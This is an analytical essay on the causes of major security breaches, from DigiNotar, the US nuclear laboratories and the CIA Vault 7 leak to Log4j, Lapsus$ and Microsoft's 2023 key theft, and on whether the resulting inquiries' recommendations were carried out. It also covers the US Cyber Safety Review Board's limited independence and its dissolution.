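DigiNotar sold digital certificates, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. Someone who can issue false ones can pose as Google and read what users send, much as the hackers with Microsoft's signing key could pass as its customers. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to create hundreds of false certificates. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites evidence that someone used them for almost two months to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran. Surveillance on that scale suggests that a state was involved, but it doesn't prove that the hacker worked for one.

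According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, DigiNotar detected an intrusion on 19 June, 13 days before the hacker first tried to make a false certificate. The company did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, it called in the security firm Fox-IT only on 30 August, and the attack bankrupted it.

Several investigations followed, each with a different job. Fox-IT collected technical facts. In its *Interim Report* it declined to draw conclusions about the design of the network or the management of security, but the facts were damaging enough. SiliconANGLE (2011) listed the worst of them:

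- All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator account could control everything.
- The administrator's password was easy to guess by brute force.
- Software on servers facing the internet was out of date.
- The company kept no central or secure logs.

According to CIO, Fox-IT's final report added that DigiNotar's network had 24 internal segments but that the firewall between them contained many exceptions. With those exceptions, DigiNotar was not enforcing the separation.

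The Dutch Safety Board asked a different question in the DigiNotar case, namely how the government protected its digital communication with citizens (*Investigation Diginotar*). The Board is a standing body that investigates accidents and disasters in order to learn from them, and it chooses its own cases, according to its later report *Kwetsbaar door software* (2021), published under its Dutch name, Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid. That makes it the most independent of the investigators here.

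The board's 2012 report found that the heads of public bodies were directly responsible for digital security but often unable to exercise that responsibility. According to Computable, they were much too remote from the problems, so they did not discuss the subject at their meetings. In reply to the report, the interior minister wrote that the board also wanted the two bodies that supervised certificate companies to start "real" supervision of whether the companies followed the rules in practice (Ministerie van BZK, *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid*, 2012). *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a separate assessment of the government's conduct, found that the criteria for supervision were unclear.

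The Safety Board therefore explains why the government depended on a weak supplier without realising it. It says much less about why DigiNotar itself tolerated a guessable password, and the DigiNotar case provides little evidence for or against the US board's diagnosis of Microsoft.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

In March 1999 President Clinton asked his intelligence advisers to examine security at the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories. Warren Rudman, a former senator, led the panel of four that produced what is usually called the Rudman report (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999)). In about 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five sites. Senior officials spoke on condition that the panel did not name them. The panel was independent of the department but served the president.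 It still criticised his administration for neglecting the problem when it took office.

In 1995 a US agency obtained a classified Chinese document that described seven American warheads. The government investigated only one of the seven cases, and looked only at bomb designers in the laboratories. The panel pointed out that many government and military bodies had had access to key details of that warhead since at least 1983, so the leak could have come from elsewhere. It had no mandate to decide who had spied. It found "plausible inferences", but no irrefutable proof, about the source and extent of most losses.

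Its findings on the weaknesses were much firmer. Guards and fences were generally good, and in places excessive. In 1996 an inspector found more than four weapons for each armed officer at Los Alamos. But a foreign agent did not need to get in by force. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, annual visits by foreigners to key laboratories grew from 3,800 to 5,900, while checks on the visitors became weaker. One laboratory had given high-level clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need classified information. Other people held clearances for convenience, such as a shorter walk from the car park.

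Computers made the insider problem worse. In 1986 inspectors warned that a user at one weapons laboratory could move classified files to an open part of the system undetected. In April 1999 the energy secretary confirmed that classified weapons codes at Los Alamos had ended up on an unclassified computer. The panel also found that one laboratory had at first refused to fix a weakness because nobody had assigned a probability to a loss.

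The first of the report's two explanations is organisational. The government had created the department in 1977 by merging more than 40 agencies and organisations, and until early 1999 one laboratory, Sandia, answered to nine security offices. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they usually said "It depends". Spending on security had fallen by about a third in a decade. In 1997 the department spent only $2.3 million of the $3.7 million set aside for counterintelligence.

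The second explanation is culture. The panel described arrogant scientists who thought that administrators did not understand their work, and managers whose attitude to security ranged from grudging acceptance to "smug disregard". Laboratories competed for contracts and researchers competed for talent and resources, which distracted managers from security. This is close to the US board's account of Microsoft. The panel admitted that the people it interviewed did not agree on how to define the laboratories' culture, though almost all of them believed it had an influence.

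The best support for the cultural explanation is how long the problems lasted. Official reviews had identified many of the same faults for more than 25 years, so their persistence is hard to blame on ignorance. But turnover at the top may have contributed as much as contempt for security. There had been nine energy secretaries in 22 years, and officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave.

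### The CIA's hacking tools

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. A CIA task force reported to the agency's leaders that October. Lawyers used its report as evidence in a trial, and Senator Ron Wyden then got the report from the Justice Department, as his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* explains. That is how the report became public, with large parts blacked out.

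The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen an estimated 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes of material in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the agency did not monitor users' activity on the software development network that held the tools, and had no robust audit of its servers. For the same reason, the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. If a hostile state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the task force wrote, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss".

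The unit that built the tools had protected them poorly. Users shared administrator passwords, could access old data indefinitely and faced no effective controls on removable drives. Most of the sensitive tools were open to people who worked on other things. The folder holding the finished versions was better protected. The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because its size of several terabytes made it harder to export. This is some evidence that large size can protect data, although the agency's upper estimate of how much the employee took was several times the folder's size.

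The task force criticised the unit in almost the same words the US board used about Microsoft. It wrote that the unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems, and blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". The task force had little reason to exaggerate, since it was criticising its own employer in an internal document.

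But the task force also recorded that the network had met all the CIA's requirements and that the agency had certified and accredited it. Teams could build "mission" systems outside the control of the main IT organisation and largely police themselves, and no single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure. The agency missed warning signs about one or more people with access, partly because medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence staff did not combine what they knew.

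### Log4j and Lapsus$

The Cyber Safety Review Board's two earlier reviews dealt with problems spread across many organisations. One concerned Log4j, software that other programs use to keep logs. When a flaw in it became public in December 2021, many organisations could not tell where they were running it, because it was built into products they had bought. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Volunteers maintained Log4j with few resources, and the companies and governments that depended on it had never had to record that they did.

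The Lapsus$ hackers, some of them juveniles, broke into companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and the login provider Okta. They tricked help-desk staff, took over employees' phone numbers to receive login codes sent by text message, paid insiders and went through contractors. Many of the victims had large security teams and expensive products, which did not protect them from these methods. Among the organisations the board heard about, those that used login apps or physical tokens instead of text messages, or quickly noticed odd account activity, were especially resilient.

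### Which causes recur

The table compares the seven inquiries, including the one on Microsoft. A dash means the inquiry did not clearly find the problem, though the organisation may still have had it.

| Case | Unknown assets | Excessive access | Missing logs | Ignored warnings | Output put before security | Unclear responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No alert for an old key | Consumer key opened business mailboxes | No record of the key's theft | Earlier state attacks on login systems | Yes, by inference | One team assumed another's code made the check |
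| SingHealth | – | Needless link to the database | – | Penetration test; administrators' sightings | – | Officer left the decision to a manager |
| DigiNotar | – | One account controlled every certificate server | No central or secure logs | Intrusion detected in June | – | Unclear criteria for supervision |
| Weapons laboratories | No central list of foreign visitors | Clearances for convenience | Poor tracking of visits and files | More than 25 years of reviews | Yes | Up to nine security offices for one laboratory |
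| CIA | – | Shared administrator passwords | No monitoring of users | Signs about people with access | Yes | No officer in charge of all systems |
| Log4j | Users could not find the software | – | – | – | – | Volunteers maintained software that others relied on |
| Lapsus$ | – | Help desks and contractors could open accounts | – | Known weakness of text-message codes | – | Security depended partly on phone companies |

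Excessive access is the most consistent finding in the cases where someone stole a secret or forged a credential. In each case, one compromised account, server or key gave the attacker much more access than its purpose required. Ignored warnings are almost as common but more ambiguous, because a large organisation receives many warnings and investigators can see afterwards which ones mattered. SingHealth's penetration test is a strong example, since IHiS knew the specific faults and had set out to fix them. Microsoft had a more general warning from earlier attacks on other companies' login systems.

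The US board's main criticism of Microsoft was that it put output before security. This problem appears clearly in only two of the other six inquiries, so the table doesn't support the idea that every serious breach comes from the same fault. Both of those inquiries concerned government bodies, which suggests that a deadline, a mission or scientific prestige can lead an organization to neglect security, just as profit can.

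### Structure and culture

Several of these failings would have continued even if managers had cared a great deal about security. SingHealth was legally responsible for its patient data but, according to MDDI, depended wholly on IHiS for the expertise to protect it. SingHealth's leaders could not see the risks IHiS was taking. The Dutch government was in a similar position with DigiNotar. At the weapons laboratories, the budget had shrunk, and security officers had no clear reporting line to anyone who could overrule a laboratory.

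Other failings came from what people valued or feared. The incident manager at IHiS expected trouble if he spoke up. Some nuclear scientists thought the rules were beneath them. More money or a reorganisation would not by itself have changed either attitude.

An outsider can check for structural faults more easily than they can find out whether a manager would report bad news. The latter takes interviews under some kind of protection, and the answer may change when a new manager takes over.

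Structural and cultural causes reinforce each other, and investigators can easily mistake a structural fault for a cultural one. For example, the CIA unit's network complied with the agency's rules, so even a team that carefully followed them could have run it without monitoring its users. The rules needed to change, whatever the team's attitude. Likewise, a proper reporting procedure at IHiS might have taken the decision away from one anxious manager.

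The Rudman panel thought about this more than the other investigators did. It argued that reorganisation was probably necessary but almost certainly not enough, and that the attitudes of laboratory staff would protect secrets better than laws or management charts. Even so, its main proposal was to move the weapons work into a separate or semi-independent agency with simpler lines of authority (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board). A government can order that change by statute, but with no guarantee that the culture will improve.

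### What case reports cannot show

Seven inquiries over a quarter of a century are too few to support statistics, and the organisations have little in common. A more basic problem is that governments and companies order inquiries after failures. Suppose that nine in ten breached organisations had ignored an auditor's warning. That would help a reviewer predict who will be breached next only if organisations that were not breached ignored such warnings less often. None of these inquiries measured how often those organisations did so.

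Some investigators did look for comparisons. The Rudman panel contrasted the weapons laboratories with NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and credited both agencies with good science and a "respectable" security record. It called this "a controlled experiment of a sort", but the comparison was not controlled. Neither agency designs nuclear warheads, so foreign spies may have tried less hard, and the panel did not publish a comparable examination of their security. The Lapsus$ review is more helpful because similar attackers tried the same tricks on many companies, some of which held out, but the board still relied on organisations that chose to talk to it.

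The sample also leaves out the state attacks that, according to RAND's experts, never become public. The CIA investigated its leak because WikiLeaks boasted about it, and somebody eventually noticed the false certificates served to Google users in Iran.

Secrecy also affects which causes readers see. Singapore held back the technical flaws, the Rudman panel put its espionage cases in a classified appendix, and the CIA's report has whole pages blacked out. Officials can publish a paragraph about poor leadership more safely than one about how to get into a network. Management and culture may therefore seem more important in the published reports than they were in the events.

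## Which recommendations were carried out

After a critical review, an organisation can promise to change, announce that it has changed, let someone check, or show that attackers now succeed less often. Press releases tend to blur these together, so it helps to grade each recommendation by how far it has got:

1. Accepted: the organisation has publicly agreed to act.
2. Reported as done: the organisation says that it has acted.
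3. Checked by an outsider: someone independent has seen enough to confirm the change.
4. Shown to reduce intrusions: there is evidence that hackers succeed less often because of the change.

Much of the advice to Microsoft, the US government, Singapore's hospitals and the nuclear weapons laboratories reached the second step. Far less reached the third, and none has convincingly reached the fourth.

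### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft accepted all the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations. In written testimony in June 2024, company president Brad Smith said Microsoft was already addressing every one, TechTarget reported. He also promised to go beyond them through the Secure Future Initiative, according to IoT World Today's *Microsoft Accepts Responsibility for Cybersecurity Breach, Vows Stronger Measures*. Microsoft began this company-wide security programme in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. It has 28 objectives in six areas: identities and secrets, separation of systems, networks, engineering, threat detection, and response.

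The board had asked Microsoft to hold its leaders responsible for security. Smith told Congress that the company would make security part of everyone's performance review. For the most senior executives, security work would determine a third of the bonus tied to individual performance, as judged by a committee of Microsoft's directors. Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received about $5 million instead of nearly $11 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly in shares.

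These changes address the complaint that Microsoft promoted managers for new features and not for fixing bugs. Outsiders can see the pay formula and the final payments, but not whether an executive has ever lost money over a particular security decision. A writer at Practical 365, a site for people who run Microsoft's products, described pay and evaluations as now "(supposed to be)" tied to security.

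In an early test of the board's advice to put security ahead of new features, Microsoft did so only after public criticism. In May 2024, a few weeks after the board gave that advice, the company announced Recall, which would regularly take pictures of a user's screen and store them in a searchable archive. Security researchers objected that a hacker could steal the archive. Microsoft delayed the feature within hours of Smith's appearance before the committee, as TechTarget noted.

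### The figures in the progress reports

Microsoft published its first detailed progress report in September 2024 and three more by July 2026. The table uses figures from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), and from the announcement that accompanied the July report, *Securing our future* (2026). Some of the November details come from the company's technical documentation.

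| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives at their target | – | – | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Objectives with significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Logins that resist phishing | 92% of employees' productivity accounts | 99.6% of users and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Business login tokens checked by a standard software library | 90% | More than 94% | – |
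| Unused tenants (separate customer or team areas in the cloud) removed | 6.3 million in total | 560,000 more | – |
| Rules for detecting attacks | More than 200 added | More than 250 in total | More than 350 in total |

The most important changes concern the signing keys. By September 2024 Microsoft had moved the keys for both consumer and business accounts into hardware security modules, devices that sign tokens without releasing the key, and it now rotates the keys automatically. After its own testers looked for weaknesses, it moved the consumer signing service to "confidential" virtual machines, which protect data even while a program is using it. By November 2025 it had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts. Microsoft says only that the changes help against the methods "we suspect" the hackers used. It can't be more definite because nobody knows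 how they got the key.

The standard library addresses the other half of the intrusion, the missing check on key types.

Microsoft is vaguer about two protections that had set its competitors apart: records of issued tokens and separate keys for customers. It reports that its token records have "high coverage for critical tokens", and it has divided up "many key types" but with limited scope for sensitive keys. It gives no percentage for either protection, so these recommendations are only partly at step two.

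Microsoft's first progress report also announced a two-year retention period for the audit logs of its identity systems, which covers the whole life of current signing keys, according to TechTarget. This is almost exactly what the board had asked for, and it should keep Microsoft from again having no logs that could show a theft. Logging is less complete in the rest of the company. In November 2025, 72% of services fully met Microsoft's logging standard, and six of seven major categories of log met the minimum retention period.

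Several of these numbers are hard to compare over time. The login figure rose from 92% to 99.97%, but Microsoft counted accounts for the first number and pairs of users and devices for the last. In its July 2026 announcement, Microsoft also said it had removed 1.4 million unused apps, but not how many remain. Other figures measure effort, such as the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or the completion rate of more than 99% among full-time employees for a mandatory course. The only published measure of attitudes is a nine-point rise since February 2024 in "engineering sentiment around security", which is hard to interpret without the scale or the questions.

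To its credit, Microsoft publishes some unflattering results. In April 2025 it reported fixing 73% of serious cloud vulnerabilities within its target time. In November it reported 72%, and attributed the drop to covering more vulnerabilities. Twenty-two months after the first report, only three objectives had reached their target.

### Who checked Microsoft's work

Microsoft's announcements do not name any outside body that checked these figures. Trade publications mostly repeated them. SecurityWeek, for example, attributed the April 2025 numbers to the company's security chief, Charlie Bell. Practical 365 wrote that it was difficult to say from the outside whether the initiative was working.

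The board had suggested that CISA find out through a yearly survey of the big cloud providers. There is no sign that CISA has published one. In July 2026 Microsoft listed as one of its lessons that security foundations last only if they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Continuous testing may well catch more faults than an annual audit, but here Microsoft is testing its own security.

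Outsiders do test Microsoft's products. At an event the company organised in early 2025, researchers found 180 new vulnerabilities in its cloud and AI systems. That July, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a more worrying flaw, which would have let him make himself an administrator of almost any business customer's tenant. He could have done this with a type of token that Microsoft's services used among themselves, because an old programming interface didn't properly check which customer the token came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

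Mollema's flaw was similar to the one used by Storm-0558, the Chinese group behind the 2023 intrusion. In both cases, an old part of the login system accepted a token that it should have rejected. Mollema found his flaw three months after Microsoft had reported that a hardened library now checked 90% of its tokens. That is real progress for a company with so many systems, but an attacker can look for the remaining 10%.

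### The SharePoint attacks

In the same month, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A researcher had demonstrated the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and Microsoft issued fixes on 8 July. The fixes were incomplete, and attackers got around them. Microsoft began releasing emergency updates on 20 July. Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group based in China.

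The hackers also copied cryptographic keys from the servers. They could use these keys to return after the owner installed the updates, unless the owner also replaced the keys. As in 2023, a stolen key stayed useful for longer than the flaw or break-in that exposed it.

These attacks are better evidence of how well Microsoft repairs known flaws, one of the Secure Future Initiative's six areas, than of whether the whole initiative failed. Microsoft had known about the weakness for two months and failed to close it. The attacks are poor evidence about the signing keys, because they affected only servers that customers ran themselves and not the cloud version of SharePoint. The US Department of Energy, one of the victims, said it had suffered little because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud. The attacks also suggest that Microsoft's older products remain a problem, as its old consumer login system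 was in 2023.

Even so, one serious failure cannot show whether Microsoft's security has improved overall. That would require knowing how many attacks its new defences have stopped and whether hackers are trying harder than before. Microsoft also says that when you "close one path, attackers move to the next", so fixing one product may lead to more attacks on another.

Nobody has reported a second theft of a Microsoft signing key, but one could have gone unnoticed, since Microsoft learned of the first only after a customer raised the alarm. It is still unknown whether Microsoft's customers are now safer from state hackers, and these recommendations have not reached step four.

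### Free security logs

The recommendation with the clearest follow-up is that cloud providers should supply important security logs free and keep them for at least six months. The log that alerted the State Department to the intrusion prompted this recommendation. Microsoft had announced in July 2023, about a week after it disclosed the intrusion, that it would give customers on cheaper licences many of the logs it had reserved for expensive ones. It also raised the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. By February 2024 the new logs were available to all US federal agencies that used the service. CISA, which had pressed for the change, published a guide to using the logs in January 2025, so an organisation outside Microsoft has confirmed that they exist and work.

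This puts the logs at step three. In September 2024, however, a software fault caused Microsoft to lose more than two weeks of some customers' security logs from different products. Customers also need staff and storage to use the logs they receive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has found that some agencies had not met federal requirements for recording and keeping logs. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) adds that the White House budget office could not show it had worked with agencies to make sure they had the resources to meet these requirements.

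Logs also do more to reveal an intrusion than to prevent one, so their effect should appear in how quickly victims notice hackers. Nobody has published figures comparing detection times before and after the change.

### SIM-swap fraud

The Lapsus$ hackers, whom the board reviewed in 2023, often took over a victim's phone number to receive login codes. A fraudster can do this by persuading a phone company to connect the number to a different phone (a "SIM swap") or by moving the number to another company ("port-out" fraud). The board advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to act against both.

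The FCC adopted rules that November. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, cited the board's recommendation and added, "That is exactly what we do today," according to DFRLab. The rules mainly require phone companies to warn customers about requests to change a SIM or move a number, let them lock their accounts, tell them what protections exist, and investigate fraud promptly, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. In its 2023 year-in-review, the Cyber Safety Review Board listed the rules among the effects of its Lapsus$ report.

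The board claimed the FCC's rules as a result of its work, but it was too early to count them as a success. More than a year later, phone companies still did not have to follow them. The official notice, FCC (2023), set a general start date of 8 January 2024 but delayed key sections indefinitely, because the White House budget office first had to approve requirements that involve collecting information. Three industry associations then asked for more time. On 5 July 2024, three days before companies had to comply, the FCC suspended all the rules until that approval came through (TLP, *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date*, 2024). The budget office approved them on 15 January 2025, but they could not take effect until the FCC published another notice.

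The phone company T-Mobile has nevertheless reported that successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*. T-Mobile gave part of the credit to identity checks and account locks, which resemble what the FCC wants. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to step four, because T-Mobile counted successful attacks and not just new defences. But T-Mobile produced the figure itself, and the period begins before both the Lapsus$ review and the FCC's rules. The company may have acted because it expected regulation, or because it was losing money and customers to fraud.

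### The Log4j advice

The Cyber Safety Review Board's first review made 19 recommendations on Log4j, the free logging software with a dangerous flaw. It is hard to tell how many were carried out, partly because of how the board wrote them. Five of those in the board's summary, *CSRB Review*, are addressed only to "organizations", such as one to invest in finding vulnerable systems. No one is responsible for whether all organizations comply, and no one could survey them all. Four more recommend only exploring, examining or studying an idea, such as a system for reporting cyber safety problems, so a government department could comply without making anything safer.

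Governments made more progress on the advice they could act on directly. CISA published a plan for the security of open-source software in September 2023, and the White House began its own initiative. A month later, federal agencies proposed that contractors keep a "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside their products. With such a list, many organisations would have known where they were running Log4j. DFRLab noted in February 2024 that these projects were not yet fully in effect and that Congress had not passed a related bill.

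More than four months after the board's report on Log4j, CISA disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Iranian government had used the flaw to get into a federal agency's network. The internet company Cloudflare reported that Log4j was still a top target in 2023. In its review of the year, the board cited this as confirmation of its prediction that the flaw would be endemic. The prediction was right, but the continued attacks also suggest that many organisations had not done what the board recommended. As a group, the Log4j recommendations are between the first and second steps.

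### What the GAO found about the board

The GAO checked whether the government had met the requirements of President Biden's 2021 order, seven of which concerned the board. In April 2024 it reported that the government had fully met six of those seven and partly met the other. The GAO did not check whether Microsoft or anyone else had followed the board's advice.

The incomplete requirement was to learn from experience. After its first review, the board had recommended improvements to its own work, including a law to give it a firm legal basis and clearer procedures for handling classified material and interviewing candidates for membership. CISA, which supported the board, told the auditors that it was making progress but gave them no evidence. In November 2024, GAO still listed its recommendation on this requirement as open. CISA planned to finish by December, and a month later the government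 disbanded the board. Marisol Cruz Cain, the GAO director responsible for the audit, had told Federal News Network that the board was "very still immature" and should look for improvements after each review.

One of the six passes was generous, because the board never did the SolarWinds review the order had asked for. The GAO counted the requirement as fully met because the government had reviewed SolarWinds in other ways, including in a report by the GAO itself, and because the board had passed on some information about it. An auditor who counts completed requirements can miss that the intended investigation never took place.

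The GAO's procedure is still a useful model for step three, though nobody used it to check the board's recommendations to companies. When a department reports that it has followed a recommendation, the auditors look for evidence before they close the case. In the same audit, they had asked for a list of critical types of software, and marked the request as done only after verifying in November 2024 that CISA had published the list.

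### Singapore after SingHealth

Singapore's government accepted all 16 recommendations from the SingHealth inquiry. It also imposed penalties much faster than the US government did. In January 2019 the privacy regulator fined SingHealth S$250,000 and IHiS, the company that ran its computers, S$750,000. IHiS dismissed two employees, demoted another and cut the pay of senior managers, including its chief executive.

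Some of the most important changes came before the inquiry finished. Within days of announcing the theft, the authorities cut off internet browsing on computers in public hospitals and clinics. In November 2018 IHiS announced 18 security measures, including stronger logins for administrators and better monitoring of databases. The health ministry later stopped sharing a chief information security officer with IHiS, so that the same person would not both oversee security and help to provide it.

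Most public evidence about these reforms comes from the ministries and companies responsible for them, so the reforms are mainly at step two. Later events do not show whether they worked. In November 2023 attackers flooded the public health network with traffic and made hospital websites unavailable for hours. A network that is secure against data theft can still be disrupted this way, and IHiS's successor, Synapxe, found no sign that the attackers had reached patient data.

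The punishments may also have discouraged staff from reporting incidents. One of the two employees IHiS dismissed was the manager who had delayed reporting the intrusion because he expected trouble. His colleagues could have concluded that they must report early, or that anyone involved in an incident is likely to lose their job.

### The nuclear security agency

In June 1999 the Rudman panel proposed a separate or semi-independent agency for the weapons laboratories. Congress passed a law creating one within four months, which is unusually fast for an inquiry's main proposal. The National Nuclear Security Administration began work in March 2000 as a semi-independent part of the Department of Energy.

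The department weakened the reform at once. When President Clinton signed the law, he objected to parts of it and told the energy secretary to let officials hold posts in both the department and the new agency. The panel had wanted simple lines of authority, and these double appointments blurred them again. A table of completed recommendations would have shown the new agency but not the double appointments, which Congress banned the following year.

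Security failures continued. In 2000, Los Alamos lost two computer drives that held nuclear weapons data and later turned up behind a photocopier. In 2006, police found classified documents from the laboratory in a trailer during a drugs investigation, and a few months later the energy secretary removed the agency's head over security lapses. In 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at a plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The department's inspector general found that guards had responded badly to alarms and that important equipment was broken.

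In 2014 a panel set up by Congress gave the harshest verdict on the reorganisation. Led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, it concluded that the reform had failed, at least as the government had carried it out. It thought that semi-independence, which was meant to fix the problem, had become part of it by confusing who was responsible for what. It recommended bringing the agency back under the clear control of the energy secretary.

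Outsiders have scrutinized the Rudman panel's proposal for a new agency more than any other recommendation here. They confirmed that the government had carried it out but doubted that it had worked. Nobody knows how much spies took before or after 1999, so the laboratories might have lost more secrets without the agency. In July 2025 the agency was among the victims of the SharePoint attacks.

### Why some advice succeeded

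Embarrassment seems to work best when a review names a single organisation. Microsoft had to answer to Congress, its customers and the press for the same set of failures, and it has published regular progress reports ever since. The many companies that used Log4j faced no such pressure, since each could assume the advice was meant for somebody else. But embarrassment fades, and it encourages an organisation to report whatever makes it look good.

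Customers with large budgets can be more persistent. The US government, which was both a victim of the 2023 intrusion and one of Microsoft's biggest customers, wanted its agencies to have logs at no extra charge. The request was specific, and Microsoft could meet it at a modest cost. A recommendation to slow down new products until security improves threatens a company's income much more, and outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the company had complied.

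Law can force changes that an organisation does not want, such as putting a new agency in charge of proud and independent laboratories, but it can be slow. The FCC had legal power over phone companies, yet its rules waited more than a year for approval. The US government modelled its cyber board on transport investigators, whose recommendations have weaker legal backing. According to DFRLab, the Department of Transportation and its agencies must answer those recommendations within 90 days, and the investigators track which ones government and industry carry out. DFRLab wanted the same for the cyber board, which had neither a right to a reply nor a tracking system.

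### What would have happened anyway

Many of these changes began before the relevant inquiry had reported. Microsoft promised free logs before the US board started on the case, and launched the Secure Future Initiative five months before the board published its findings. The FCC had opened its work on SIM swaps in 2021, two years before the Lapsus$ review. Singapore's hospitals went offline while the inquiry was still starting. DFRLab noticed the same problem with open-source software, where the proposed rule on lists of components fitted the board's advice but cited Biden's 2021 order as its source. DFRLab suggested that the Log4j and SolarWinds incidents might have done more to cause such changes than the board's reports.

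The reports most likely made existing plans faster, broader or more specific, though nobody can say by how much. Microsoft expanded its initiative after the board's criticism and said that it was including the recommendations. Some later changes, such as the two-year retention of logs about signing keys, follow the board's wording so closely that coincidence is unlikely. The FCC might have finished its rules later, or not at all, if Rosenworcel had not been able to cite a federal board's support for them. An inquiry can also keep attention on a subject after news coverage fades.

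The Microsoft report addressed 12 of its 25 recommendations to cloud providers in general. If Microsoft has adopted these faster than Amazon, Google and Oracle, that would suggest that public criticism made a difference. CISA's proposed yearly survey would have collected the data needed for this comparison.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Reported as done | Checked by an outsider | Shown to reduce intrusions |
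|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: protect and rotate signing keys | Yes | Yes | No checker named | No |
| Microsoft: separate keys and records of tokens | Yes | Partly | No checker named | No |
| Microsoft: hold leaders responsible | Yes | Yes | Formula and total pay are public | No |
| Cloud providers: free security logs | Yes, by Microsoft | Yes, by Microsoft | Yes, by CISA | No figures on faster detection |
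| FCC: rules against SIM swaps | Yes | Adopted in 2023, then suspended | Public records confirm adoption and delay | No; T-Mobile's reported fall began earlier |
| Log4j: 19 recommendations | Partly | Partly | No systematic check | No; still a top target in 2023 |
| US board: improve its own work | Yes | Partly | Yes; GAO saw no evidence of progress | Not applicable |
| SingHealth: 16 recommendations | Yes | Largely | Mostly the government's own oversight | No |
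| Weapons laboratories: semi-independent agency | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes; the 2014 panel judged that it had failed | No |

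## The US board's independence, powers and dissolution

A new administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board less than ten months after the board published its report on Microsoft, before it could check whether the company had followed its advice. The Department of Homeland Security housed the board, supplied its chair, chose most of its work and could dismiss all its members with a memo. Critics had warned about this dependence from the start, although it did not stop the board from publishing a severe report on one of the world's most powerful companies.

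### The SolarWinds review that never happened

Biden's order had told the board to begin with SolarWinds, a software company with thousands of American customers, and the White House wanted recommendations within 90 days of the board's creation. Russian intelligence had broken into SolarWinds and used that access, along with a flaw in a Microsoft product, to steal information from several agencies, including the Treasury.

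The department chose Log4j instead. Rob Silvers, the board's chair and an undersecretary in the department, told ProPublica that others had already "closely studied" SolarWinds. According to Federal News Network, he had earlier said that in choosing cases he considered whether an incident was severe, whether a deep study would turn up new facts, whether others had already examined it closely, and whether a review would serve the national interest.

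These are sensible questions, but the department applied them unevenly. Security companies already knew the Lapsus$ hackers well when the board took them as its second case. John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told senators that the resulting report seemed to repeat a lot of existing advice. If earlier study ruled out SolarWinds, it is hard to see why it did not rule out Lapsus$. DFRLab wanted the board to choose cases by published criteria and invite comments on its choices, so that outsiders could challenge such inconsistencies.

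The earlier studies of SolarWinds also had a large gap. According to ProPublica, Microsoft had long known about the flaw that the Russian hackers exploited and had refused to fix it, but no public government review looked into this. GAO's 2022 study covered the effects on federal agencies and did not involve Microsoft. The National Security Council did a review in 2021 but kept it secret.

GAO reversed its position when it concluded that the government had met this requirement. Its draft report had recommended a SolarWinds review, but the department objected that this would duplicate earlier work and that the 90-day deadline had been "unachievable". GAO then accepted the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside the footnotes, and the secret review, which its auditors had not seen, though they had interviewed people who worked on it.

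Senator Ron Wyden suspected that the department avoided SolarWinds because a review would have exposed negligence by the government, whose defences had missed the attack. DFRLab mentioned another possibility, that the board could not have handled such a prominent case without the power to compel evidence. Neither explanation has been proved. Either way, the arrangement was bad because the department that chose the cases was also responsible for the civilian government's cyber defences.

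Wyden also thought that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. The department replied that the two incidents were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have found the same gaps. The methods did differ, since the Russian hackers forged login tokens with keys from customers' own servers and the Chinese group used one of Microsoft's keys. A SolarWinds review might also never have reached the old consumer login system. But investigators who had just studied forged tokens would have had good reason to ask how Microsoft protected its own keys. If they had met the order's deadline, they would have asked a year before the first known break-in.

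### Members with other jobs

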